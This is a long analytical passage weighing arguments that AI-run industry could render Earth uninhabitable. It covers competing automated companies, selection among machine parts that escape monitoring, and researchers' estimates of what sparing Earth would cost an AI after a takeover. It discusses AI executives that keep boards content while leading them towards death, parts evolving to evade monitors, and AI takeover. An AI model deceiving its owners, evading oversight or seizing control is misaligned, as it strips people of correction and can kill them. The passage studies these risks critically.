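An industry a thousand times the present size would kill most life on land, but it would reach that size only if something kept it growing despite the damage. Critch thinks competition between companies would keep it growing. Landry and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen think natural selection among machine parts would, even if the machines started out with the goal of protecting people. If either argument is right, good intentions would not be enough to save the biosphere.

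### Competition between automated companies

Critch's production web scenario depends on four claims: companies that automate more will beat those that automate less, the automated companies will come to need nothing from people, their pursuit of output will displace their owners' goals, and by then nobody will be able to stop them.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch supports the claim about automation by comparing the economy to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, a company that refuses to automate falls behind while the others carry on, so he thinks fixing one company's AI would achieve little. A later reviewer doubted that economies are so efficient, since big companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may resist. Both points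 are true, but they mostly affect how long the process takes.

Critch expects companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing to become self-sufficient by trading with each other. In his fastest scenario, this takes about a year. Companies then build factories that make more factories, each assembled in six hours and producing five more a day. If each factory covered a hectare, they would cover all the land on Earth in about two weeks. Solar power could not support this growth rate. A hectare of panels generates about 35 billion joules of electricity a day, or 7 billion for each new factory, which is enough to make roughly 350 kilograms of steel. Spread over a hectare, that steel would be thinner than kitchen foil. The slower scenarios, in which the companies grow over years, don't have this problem.

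The claim that companies would put output ahead of their owners' wishes drew the most criticism. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop methods for training models with human feedback, asked why a company would maximise production if its AI did what the shareholders wanted. Such a company would automate, trade and reinvest as fast as its rivals, but its shareholders would still decide what to do with the proceeds. He asked Critch to describe one decision in which an obedient AI chief executive would stop trying to keep the shareholders alive.

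Critch replied that obedience is a matter of degree. In his scenario, each company's board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to check the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cancels them to keep up with rivals, while wishing that the rivals would stop cancelling theirs. Small faults then accumulate. Critch points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, but this applies to a company only if each fault compounds the last and nobody corrects any of them.

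Christiano answered that an AI which keeps the board happy from day to day while leading it towards death is a standard case of a misaligned system, one that doesn't do what its owners want. That seems right. Critch and Christiano agree that the companies in the story fail their owners, but Critch would fix this with agreements between companies, and Christiano with better AI.

Christiano also thought that a company could protect human interests at very little cost to its growth. The growth formula from the previous section, *g* = *s*/*v* − *d*, shows how strongly competition would punish it for doing so. Suppose one company reinvests everything and another spends 1 per cent of its output on protecting people. With *v* at 1.4, the careful company grows more slowly by

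0.01/1.4 ≈ 0.007 a year

At that pace, industry would grow a thousandfold in 11 years, and the careless company would then be about 8 per cent larger than the careful one. It would take a century to become twice as large. But if protection took 20 per cent of output, the careless company would be nearly five times as large after 11 years. Whether competition eliminates careful companies therefore depends on how much of their output protection takes.

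Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, disputed the claim that nobody could stop the companies. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion a year, and China over $14 trillion. Their governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn these governments' leaders that they were about to die, and the major powers are few enough to strike a bargain. Shulman acknowledged that this could fail if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could block them.

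This is a strong objection to a story in which AI obeys its owners. Governments have handled climate change badly, but most of today's leaders do not expect to die of it. Even so, Critch put the chance that a race between cultures would end in extinction this century at 10 per cent or more.

### Industrial dehumanization

Critch later gave much higher odds. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) estimates a 35 per cent chance that people lose control of one of the first AI systems with general intelligence and die out as a result, and a 50 per cent chance that they avoid this but gradually hand the economy over to machines, then die from pollution, shortages, war or a mixture of these. He calls the gradual handover industrial dehumanization and places four-fifths of its probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040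 and 2050. In total, he thinks humanity has an 85 per cent chance of being dead by 2050.

Critch divides the economy into industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, and industries that only people need, such as farming, health care and education. In his account, the machine industries grow until the human ones decline. This avoids Christiano's objection because the machines may obey their owners perfectly, but some owners don't mind if humanity ends. Critch calls this attitude successionism and expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to go along with it. He bases this estimate partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which led him to conclude that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, already feel this way.

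Even if Critch is right about AI developers, they would have to prevail over everyone else. One commenter on his post argued that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power, so the harder task is recognising the danger in time. Critch proposes strengthening the industries that serve people, and he has founded a health care company to help do this. Another commenter asked how those industries could protect themselves without economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that people must keep some power of this kind to survive.

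His percentages are personal judgements, and he gives no model to support them. His dates also leave little room for delay. In Binder's model, a fully automated industry takes 14 to 22 years to grow a thousandfold, so full automation would have to arrive by about 2030 for waste heat to make nearly the whole planet unlivable by 2050. Hunger could come sooner, because an industry a hundred times the present size might take most farmland.

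*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how Earth might become unfit for life without anyone intending it. It sorts the ways AI could kill nearly everyone by who intends the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, AI systems or nobody. In the scenario where nobody intends it, household robots become common from 2027, and some countries later give them legal rights. In 2030 unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity. They soon do nearly all the work and most of the buying, and they outnumber human voters. Landowners earn more from solar panels than from crops, and pollution that is harmless to machines rises in some regions. The world abandons farming, and most people starve within a few years.

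Solar panels already earn more per hectare than most crops. A hectare of solar farm can sell very roughly $25,000 of electricity a year, while a hectare of wheat brings in less than $1,000. Panels have not displaced farming because supplying all the energy people use today would take very little land. At a hundred times today's energy use, farmers would have to compete with panels nearly everywhere. One person's share of the world's cropland is 0.2 hectares, and outbidding a solar farm for it would cost about $5,000 a year, which someone who had lost their job to a robot could not afford.

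A government could prevent this by protecting farmland, as many already do. The scenario therefore depends mostly on people losing the influence of their votes as well as their wages. Critch and Tsimerman include both losses. Their machines also deliberately kill violent protesters "as pests", though most of the deaths in the scenario come from hunger.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* also describes a scenario in which AI rulers harvest the biosphere, including people, as building material and fuel for carbon-based AI systems. In this scenario, the deaths result directly from the harvesting rather than from a side effect.

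### Selection among machine parts

Ellen and Landry call their argument substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material a thing is made of, and they argue that self-sustaining machinery would evolve to meet the needs of its own material at the expense of living things. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts on the theory, nobody can build such machinery in a form that is compatible with life, even in principle. Will Petillo, in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out the argument in nine steps without endorsing it:

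1. No system can completely sense, predict and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligent AI cannot foresee.
3. Some of its new parts will therefore act to grow more than the AI intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Preventing this takes more control than any system can have.
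6. Parts that serve their own needs gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore keeps expanding and eventually destroys all life as a side effect.

The argument treats an AI as a population of parts. If an update makes a repair robot's software order slightly more spare robots than the work requires, robots with that software will soon become more numerous, although nobody wanted them and the robot has no wish to multiply. Petillo compares such parts to cancer cells, most of which the immune system destroys, but a few of which survive and kill the body. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen reports Landry's estimate that the process would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years.

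Critics generally accept that an AI could not predict everything, but they question whether its parts would vary enough for selection to matter. Selection needs differences that pass from one copy to the next, and computers can copy almost perfectly. An AI could attach a 256-bit checksum to its software, a number calculated from the software that almost always changes if any part of the software does. A random error would leave the checksum unchanged about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. If 10²⁰ machines each checked a corrupted copy every second for 10 billion years, they would almost certainly detect every error. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in*, use error correction of this kind to argue that AI-run institutions could preserve complex goals for millions of years.

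Ellen replies that error correction works for bits but not for everything a machine does. A checksum compares software with a fixed original, but a learning machine has to change its software. In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen points out that a neural network may contain functions that appear only when it receives certain inputs, so even unchanged software can behave differently as the world changes. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen complains that physicists and mathematicians who propose error correction as a solution don't understand what it involves in practice.

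The reply shows that checksums alone would not be enough. But an AI could keep its purpose without freezing all its software, by keeping only its goals and the rules for monitoring new parts unchanged and letting everything else learn. The remaining problem is whether it would notice when parts that had learned something new began to work against those goals.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich raise a related doubt about Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make AI selfish. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, in which people choose traits such as obedience, so selection need not favour selfishness, even in a ruthless market. They agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision. Ellen and Landry are writing about that kind of machinery, so the objection applies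 to their argument only if something other than humans supervises the breeding. In his 2026 Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry contrasts evolutionary scenarios with instrumental convergence, which he thinks rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked.

### Whether control has to fail

Ellen and several commenters call the fifth step the main crux. Petillo says proving it is beyond the scope of his post. When a reader asked for the proof, Ellen answered that the argument was unfamiliar and that readers would need patience to follow it before any formal version could help. In 2025 the programme of HΩ's *Limits to Control Workshop* listed a forthcoming paper on limits to control by Anders Sandberg and two colleagues. The published case is thin for a claim that something is impossible at any level of intelligence.

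Petillo illustrates the step with the three-body problem. Three objects orbiting each other are easy to simulate, but tiny errors grow exponentially, so the simulation soon diverges from reality. He suggests that the world an AI had to manage might work the same way.

The James Webb Space Telescope shows that people can control a system of this kind without predicting it far ahead. The telescope, the Sun and Earth are themselves a three-body problem. The telescope circles a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth where an error in its path grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every 23 days. Operators measure the path and correct it with short bursts of the thrusters about every 21 days. If each correction leaves an error of size *δ*, the error before the next one is about

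*δe*^(21/23) ≈ 2.5*δ*

The error never gets much larger, because the operators correct it about as quickly as it grows. Unpredictability makes control fail only when errors grow faster than operators correct them or when nobody measures what is going wrong.

One critic of Petillo's post similarly argued that people run complicated systems with very low failure rates by keeping backups and not pushing equipment to its limits, and that a more intelligent system should do this better. A defender of the post's argument replied with the example of Boeing. After two 737 Max crashes, the company and its regulator were watching more closely, but small mistakes still combined in a way that nobody was checking for, and a panel blew off another 737 Max in flight because workers had not put back its bolts.

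The example shows that control is never perfect. Airlines have still cut fatal accidents from dozens per million flights in the late 1950s to well under one today, partly by investigating each failure and changing what they check. Flying can be safe without a guarantee that every bolt is in place, and the biosphere could likewise survive many failures if something corrected them in time.

How much control would be enough depends on how strongly selection favours the unwanted parts. Let *p* be their share of industry, *s* their advantage in yearly growth over other parts, and *c* the fraction of them that monitors find and remove each year. While *p* is small,

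d*p*/d*t* ≈ (*s* − *c*)*p*

Without monitoring, parts that began as a millionth of industry and had an advantage of 3 per cent a year would make up half of it after about 460 years, close to Landry's limit. If monitors removed 4 per cent of these parts a year, their share would shrink. Monitors would only have to remove unwanted parts faster than they spread, which requires far less than perfect control.

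Ellen has a good answer to this. Monitoring removes the parts that monitors can detect and leaves the ones they can't. Selection would therefore push *c* down over time, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. Better monitoring would only produce parts that were better at escaping it.

However, a part can hide its code more easily than its effects. To threaten the biosphere, the unwanted parts would have to take up land, release heat or emit large amounts of gas, and satellites can already measure all of these. Ellen agrees that temperature can be measured and controlled, but says that machines would also need countless subtler conditions that no monitor could track. Long-lasting chemicals fit this description best. Industry made chlorofluorocarbons for more than 40 years before chemists realised in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, but governments agreed to limit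 them in 1987, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

A larger system is not always harder to control. Large whales have at least a thousand times as many cells as people, and some live twice as long, yet there is no sign that they die of cancer more often. Evolution has evidently given them better protection. But a whale's cancer does not spread to other whales, whereas a single machine system covering the planet would have no healthy copy elsewhere to replace it if control failed.

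### Whether the machines would stop themselves

If people can work out that an AI would eventually become deadly, an AI that cared about people could work it out too. A commenter on Petillo's post compared such an AI to a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf at the next full moon and kills himself to save the village. The defenders replied that by then the AI might have spread across the world and its harmful parts might already have taken control. They also argued that an attempt to shut everything down would spare the parts that were hardest to switch off. Petillo agreed that this reply is much weaker for an AI still in a laboratory, which might only have to persuade its makers to stop.

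*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) reaches a similar result with an economic model in which an AI that makes paperclips could build a second AI specialised in gaining power. If people cannot control the second AI, the paperclip AI cannot either, so it decides not to switch the second AI on. This gives only partial reassurance, because the model covers a new machine that the first AI recognises as dangerous, while Ellen is concerned about ordinary parts that gradually become dangerous.

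Mitchell Porter, who debated the theory with Ellen at length, suggested that the machines could leave Earth. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island, and argued that some machines might go but those that stayed would multiply. This is a good reply unless most of the machines can stop the rest from expanding on Earth. Porter gave examples of groups restraining themselves, such as Hindus in India, most of whom don't eat the cattle around them. Ellen answered that the custom is only a few thousand years old, that some people in India do slaughter cattle, and that machines would need almost total compliance. The last point again assumes that nobody could stop the few machines that broke the rule.

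Porter also noted that competitors have formed partnerships in evolution. For example, the mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria. Ellen replied that such partnerships last because both sides gain, and asked what people could offer machines that did every job better. Mitochondria are not an encouraging model, since those in humans have kept only 37 genes of their own and cannot live outside a cell. Evolution gives little reason to expect a partnership in which one side contributes nothing, so the machines would need another reason to keep people around.

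### Landry's barrier

Landry's own argument, as Yen summarises it, concerns whether machines and living things could be kept apart. Silicon chemistry works mostly between 500 and 3,000 °C and carbon chemistry between −100 and 500 °C, so Landry expects machines to create conditions that would kill living things. Living things would need a barrier around their territory, and only machines would be strong enough to maintain it. The barrier would have to stay perfect forever, because one small hole would let in machines that multiplied without limit. The machines would also need a reason to maintain it, but Landry thinks people can trade only physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, and machines would not need to buy any of these.

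The argument about trade assumes that machines would protect people only in return for something. Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, objected that this restates the ordinary alignment problem. A machine built to care about people would protect them without getting anything in return, so Landry has to show that nobody could build one. Landry replied that two agents can stay aligned only to the extent that they share a metabolism, meaning the way they take energy and materials from their surroundings. But agents that share a metabolism often become rivals because they need the same food. People have fought over farmland for thousands of years, while solar-powered machines would not need grain.

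The barrier would not have to be perfect either, if someone could repair the damage after a breach. Rats reached South Georgia on ships and killed the island's ground-nesting birds for two centuries. Conservationists then dropped poisoned bait across the infested parts of the island, and in 2018 they declared it free of rodents. Intelligent machines that escaped through a breach would be much harder to remove than rats, but other machines would be removing them. Yen also considers whether an AI could protect people by tracking a few conditions such as temperature. He responds with arguments about control and payment, but does not show that those conditions are too hard to measure.

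### Whether a chip factory's needs become the planet's

Petillo writes that the incompatibility of machines and life "seems non-controversial". As evidence, he cites the temperatures and chemicals used to make silicon wafers, which are deadly to people, and the environmental damage from industrial growth. Ellen adds that silicon has to be melted at over 1,400 °C and that chips compute best in extreme cold, while people need to stay near room temperature throughout their lives.

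The deadly conditions are inside the equipment. A person's stomach contains acid strong enough to kill most bacteria, but people don't need acidic surroundings. Chip factories likewise enclose their furnaces and poisonous gases, and people work in the same building. Servers run best in air that also suits people. The seventh step would support the conclusion that all life dies only if machines gained from making the outdoors like the inside of a furnace. Preventing rust is the strongest reason to change the air, but sealing and coating equipment would be cheaper until industry had doubled about 12 times.

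Petillo's evidence about industrial growth is better, but it concerns the amount of industry, whatever the machines are made of. Yen expects even machines built from carbon to compete with us for resources, and points out that people outcompeted chimpanzees, which have nearly the same bodies as we do. Competition for land and energy is therefore a much stronger basis for the argument than incompatible chemistry. It also leads to a less absolute conclusion, because chimpanzees have lost most of their habitat but still exist.

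Petillo says human industry differs from machine industry because people depend on their environment, so they have a reason to restrain it. He asks why machines under constant selection would leave any part of the biosphere alone. Part of the answer is that waste heat would make machines with ordinary chips fail before it heated the rock enough to kill the last microbes there. That limit would not save people, forests or fish. Their survival would depend on whether something else restrained the machines' growth, and the argument for the fifth step has not shown that nothing could.

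### The Great Oxidation

Porter said that an ecology of machines might displace ours, just as oxygen-using life is widely believed to have wiped out most of an older ecosystem. Early organisms lived without oxygen, and many would have died in it. Then cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, began to release oxygen as waste.

Oxygen built up in the air very slowly. Cyanobacteria were probably making it well before 2.5 billion years ago, but iron dissolved in the sea and gases from volcanoes consumed nearly all of it. It began to accumulate in the air about 2.4 billion years ago. The first rise, from almost none to a small but lasting amount, seems to have taken one to ten million years. For most of the next 1.8 billion years, oxygen probably stayed at a tenth of today's level or less. It came close to today's level only within the last 600 million years.

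Nobody knows how many species died, because microbes leave few fossils. Many older groups survived in places that oxygen did not reach, such as mud, deep rock and, much later, animal guts. They are still abundant, and microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen produce more than half of the roughly 600 million tonnes of methane that enters the air each year. Other microbes evolved ways to use oxygen, which lets a cell get about 15 times as much energy from sugar as fermentation does, and animals could not exist without oxygen.

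The Great Oxidation supports one part of the case against machine industry, which is that organisms can transform the whole atmosphere through their waste, without meaning to and without needing the new air themselves. Cyanobacteria gained from the sunlight they captured, and the oxygen was a byproduct. But the older microbes had at least a million years to adapt. A microbe that divides once a day would go through 365 million generations in that time, whereas a forest tree might have one or two generations while a fast-growing industry expanded a thousandfold. The older microbes could also survive in wet sediment, where oxygen never penetrated far. Trees and people would have no such refuge, because heat from an industry that large would eventually reach every forest and sea.

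## What it would cost machines to keep Earth habitable

Machines that did not value life might still preserve it if they needed it. James Lovelock, the chemist who proposed that living things regulate Earth's climate (the Gaia hypothesis), thought machines would need life to keep cool. If he was wrong, life's survival depends on the machines giving something up to preserve it, and several AI researchers have estimated how much.

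### Lovelock's argument that machines need life

In his 2019 book *Novacene*, Lovelock predicts that today's AI will lead to self-sufficient electronic beings far more intelligent than people. He calls them cyborgs, though they contain no flesh. In an extract published in Nautilus as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he tells readers not to fear them because, "initially at least", they will need the whole organic world to keep Earth cool. The sun has brightened by about 20 per cent in 3.5 billion years, and Lovelock credits life with preventing the planet from overheating. NZ Herald reports that he compares a slate roof with a conifer on a hot day, when the tree is cooler because it evaporates water.

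In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, Lovelock puts the limit for any life on an ocean planet, including electronic life, at 47 °C. Chips can run much hotter than that, but he is concerned that if the planet's average temperature passed 47 °C, Earth would move irreversibly towards the state of Venus. Machines that meant to stay on Earth would want to prevent this, but they might not need living things to do it.

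The conifer is a poor guide to how life cools the planet. Evaporation takes heat from the leaf, but the vapour gives the heat back to the air when it condenses, and Earth as a whole still has to radiate it to space. Plants cool the whole planet mainly by removing carbon dioxide. Their roots, and the microbes around them, speed up the reaction of the gas with silicate rock:

CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

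If land plants vanished, this weathering would slow and carbon dioxide from volcanoes would build up. The planet would warm until the rock reacted as fast as before. *Climate Cycling on Early Mars Caused by the Carbonate-Silicate Cycle* (2016) estimates that Earth would end up about 7 °C warmer, at an average of 22 °C. The adjustment would take hundreds of thousands of years.

Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, simulated 4.5 billion years of Earth's history without life. The simulated planet ended with an ocean, no oxygen, and Earth's pre-industrial temperature and carbon dioxide level. They conclude that a planet may not need life to stay habitable. The matching temperature is weak evidence for this because they adjusted the model's clouds to produce it. The adjusted clouds cover only 8 per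 cent of the planet, which they call unrealistically low.

Lovelock points to chalk cliffs, made from plankton shells, as the place where life put the carbon dioxide. But calcium carbonate also forms without organisms once seawater contains enough of its ingredients, so much of that carbon would probably have ended up in rock anyway.

A sudden loss of life would warm the planet much sooner, because dead matter decays. If nearly all the organic carbon in living things, soils and the sea became carbon dioxide, the planet might warm by 5 to 8 °C over the following centuries. Bare ground reflects more sunlight than forest, which would offset some of this warming. Lovelock is therefore right that machines would lose something by killing the biosphere, but they could replace what they lost with little effort.

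### Cooling the planet without plants

Volcanoes release about 330 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as people emit in three days. To stop it from building up, machines could grind about a billion tonnes of basalt a year and spread it where rain would weather it. Mines already move nearly 40 times as much rock. At 20 kilowatt-hours a tonne, the grinding would use about a ten-thousandth of the energy people use now. Finer grinding would use a few times more.

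The warming from decay would come too fast for crushed rock to counter, so machines would have to reflect sunlight. To offset 8 °C, they would have to reflect about 10 more watts per square metre, averaged over the globe. Lovelock expected that cyborgs might do this with mirrors on the ground (Powell, 2019, *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*). A mirror sends very roughly 100 watts per square metre more back to space than the ground it covers, so the mirrors would have to cover about a third of all land.

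A haze of sulphuric acid droplets in the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth using much less energy. It would need a few hundred million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, which copper smelters would produce as waste if the industry were ten times its present size. Lifting 400 million tonnes a year to 20 kilometres takes at least 2.5 gigawatts, a ten-thousandth of present energy use, though real aircraft would need many times more. Machines could instead cool only their own computers. Chilling a data centre's air by 8 °C would add very roughly a tenth to its electricity use.

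*What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene* quotes a passage from the book in which only electronic life can guide Gaia through the crises ahead, so life depends on the machines instead of the other way round. Powell describes how the cyborgs, which need no oxygen or water, might replace plants with silicon versions, including trees that grow batteries. Lovelock expected that "organic Gaia will probably die" in the end. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, in the London Review of Books, objects that even if the machines did want forests, it isn't clear that they would need people to help control the climate.

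By Lovelock's argument, machines have a reason to keep Earth cool, but only a temporary reason to keep it alive. While industry is small, forests help cool the planet for free. If industry grew to a hundred times its present size, its solar panels could need more than a third of Earth's land, and replacing the forests' cooling would cost far less than the land was worth. A large part of the warming would by then come from waste heat, which plants can't remove.

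### Soares, Christiano and the month's delay

Machines that don't need the biosphere may still leave it alone, because destroying it would gain them little. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives three reasons why an AI with no concern for life would destroy it anyway. The AI could grow faster by burning living matter for energy. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligent AI might build another that threatened the first.

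Soares recalls that a square metre of biosphere holds about as much energy as it receives from sunlight in ten days, though he says he hasn't done the calculation for years. His figure is about right, since the world's 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry living matter contain roughly 130 million joules per square metre of land, or eight days of sunlight. An industry a thousand times the present size would use all that energy in about 11 days.

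Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should say how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed it would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. He agreed that the fastest possible development would wreck the human habitat and kill many people. He found this much more plausible than people dying because a Dyson sphere blocked their sunlight. But he thought keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year". A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment.

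Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave similar figures in 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. He ranks three things that an AI could do for people after taking over:

- Preserving Earth, by avoiding catastrophic environmental damage, is the most expensive but would probably still cost less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources.
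- Keeping people in shelters while industry destroys the environment outside is cheaper.
- Scanning people's brains and keeping only the digital copies, or uploads, might cost about a trillionth.

In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt adds that building shelters and moving people into them would probably delay the AI by less than a month. Sparing Earth would delay it by less than three years, and probably less than one.

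### How much of the universe a delay loses

These fractions are so small because they compare Earth with everything the AI could ever reach. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies away, so light or spacecraft leaving Earth today can never reach most of the galaxies that astronomers can see. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the part that people could still influence the "affectable universe". It contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars.

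The edge of this region is now about 16.5 billion light years away, measured by the present distances of the galaxies. A spacecraft that leaves a year later, travelling at nearly the speed of light, reaches one light year less far. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a delay of Δ*t* years loses a fraction

*f* ≈ 3Δ*t* / (16.5 × 10⁹)

of everything within reach. One year loses about 1.8 parts in ten billion, or between three and four galaxies. One month loses 15 trillionths. The fraction is the same for slower ships that hold a constant speed, because their total range shrinks in the same proportion as the distance they lose. Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to delays of between two days and five and a half years, and Greenblatt's upper limit of three years costs about half a billionth.

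The arithmetic is sound, but neither Christiano nor Greenblatt shows how he arrived at the length of the delay. One rough way to estimate it is to suppose that the machines start an industry in space with equipment from Earth, and that the amount they can send is proportional to the size of industry here. Unrestrained machines first expand industry on Earth to a thousand times its present size, while restrained machines stop at ten times, which most ecosystems might survive if the power is clean. The restrained machines therefore start in space with a hundredth as much equipment and stay about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100) behind.

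If industry doubles every year, the restrained machines are delayed by 6.6 years and so lose 1.2 billionths of the affectable universe. That is slightly more than Greenblatt allows. The delay would be only a month if industry doubled every four or five days, which might be possible for Forethought's microscopic machines but not for ordinary factories. The delay could also be much shorter if the first launch needed little equipment. *Space races*, a report on how to settle the universe fast, refers to an earlier design in which a civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy.

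### Machines that can't wait or can't leave

The cost is tiny only for an AI that is patient, has no rivals and can leave Earth.

| The machines' situation | What they do to spare Earth | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, without rivals, able to reach other galaxies | Wait a month | 15 trillionths of their resources |
| The same | Wait 6.6 years | 1.2 billionths |
| Able to use all the sun's light but not to leave the solar system | Leave Earth its sunlight | 0.45 billionths |
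| Value each year 5 per cent less than the one before | Wait a month | 0.4 per cent |
| Racing an equal rival, with both doubling every month | Wait a month | They fall to half the rival's size |
| Confined to Earth | Stop at 10 times today's industry, not 500 | 98 per cent of their output |

Greenblatt accepts that an impatient AI might not wait. He adds that impatience makes a takeover less likely, since such an AI would care less about the distant future and have more reason to accept a deal with people.

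Rivals are a more serious problem. An AI that waits a month loses almost nothing if its rivals wait too, but if it waits alone, they may take most of what it would have gained, even though the total hardly changes. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could win quickly. If he is right, an AI would lose less by waiting than Christiano fears. Rivals could also agree to wait together, if each could check on the others.

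An AI confined to Earth would give up the most by sparing it, because it has nowhere else to build. Industry could grow to 500 times its present size and still be just below the lowest estimate of the threshold for a runaway greenhouse. Machines could tolerate those conditions, but nearly everything on land would die. Most of the damage described in earlier sections would also happen while industry was still on Earth. The argument that machines would give up little by restraining themselves therefore works only if they look far enough ahead to weigh a few years of slower growth on Earth against billions of years elsewhere.

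### Why a tiny cost might still be too much

Suppose that an AI values everything it could do with its resources at *W* and life on Earth at *L*. If sparing Earth costs a fraction *f* of its resources, it does so when

*L* > *fW*

With *f* at a billionth, a very small *L* is enough, but an *L* of zero is not, however small *f* is. Soares set out to argue this second point, about an AI that is "truly indifferent" to life. He doesn't discuss whether a real AI would care a little, except to say that making it do so is almost as hard as making it share human values altogether.

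Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in MIRI's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, a reply to people who believe that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else in it. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger that amount, but he won't do it just because he is rich.

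Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people could trade with the machines for sunlight. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the law doesn't guarantee that a person's work is worth more than the land and sunlight needed to keep that person alive. After cars replaced them, most horses could do no work worth the price of their feed, and many were slaughtered. A critic in the comment thread *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* accepted that machines wouldn't spare the sunlight if they didn't care about people.

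All of this is convincing if an AI places no value on life, but Christiano and Greenblatt mostly dispute whether a real AI would be like that. Christiano thinks AI systems will probably have messy preferences, as people do, and that there are many ways for them to care slightly about the civilisation that created them. Greenblatt adds that someone else, such as aliens the AI met later, might pay it to keep people alive. He put the chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that this motivation would exist and be enough to save them at about 70 per cent.

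One commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. Suppose you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and both cost the same. If the value of a basket with *x* peaches and *y* apples is 5*x* + 0.05*y*, the best basket contains only peaches. You would spend 1 per cent of your fruit budget on apples only if each extra peach were worth less than the last, for example if the basket's value were 99 log *x* + log *y*.

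The objection matters because *fW* is enormous in absolute terms. A month's delay loses about 15 billion stars, or nearly two for every person alive. An AI that valued each extra star as much as the last would wait only if it valued each person at nearly two stars, which is more than caring slightly. Greenblatt answered that he means an AI that cares enough to spend a small share of whatever it has, however large. He points out that even people who try to maximise the total good wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy.

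People often behave as Greenblatt describes, but that is weak evidence about machines, and several commenters saw no reason to expect machines to do the same. Greenblatt later estimated a roughly 35 per cent chance that an AI would itself care enough about people to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on them. He also raised his estimate of the chance that, if an AI took over, a rapid industrial expansion would kill most people, from about 25 to 35 per cent. Like Critch's percentages, these are personal judgements.

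An AI that cared slightly might also want Earth to be different. Soares compares such an AI to people who decide to preserve nature but first remove the suffering of wild animals, and end up with something quite different. A machine that liked having humans around might similarly prefer an improved version of them.

### Levin's objection that people would fight

John Clark Levin, who also commented on Greenblatt's post, doubts that industrial growth would kill people slowly and by accident. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or be exterminated as a threat. The AI could kill people through side effects alone only if it had first disempowered them almost instantly. It would also have to care just enough about people to take over without bloodshed, but not enough to mind killing billions of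 them afterwards.

Levin therefore expects either very few deaths or almost total extinction. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He gives an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligent AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of humanity, a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer, and a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or keeps a few survivors as if in a zoo.

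The objection is strong against any scenario in which people can see the danger and still have weapons, factories and governments. It is weaker if they have already lost these, as in Critch's production web, or if industry grows so fast that the warning comes late. A secure AI would also have little reason to exterminate people who resisted. Another commenter on Soares's post calculated that guarding each person with several superintelligent police would use little energy compared with keeping that person alive.

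Levin's argument also applies only to people. Forests and fish can't resist, and they gain nothing if an AI kills their human defenders first. A war might end human industry quickly and give wildlife a few good years, but the machines' industry would then expand with no people left to oppose it.

### Saving people without saving the biosphere

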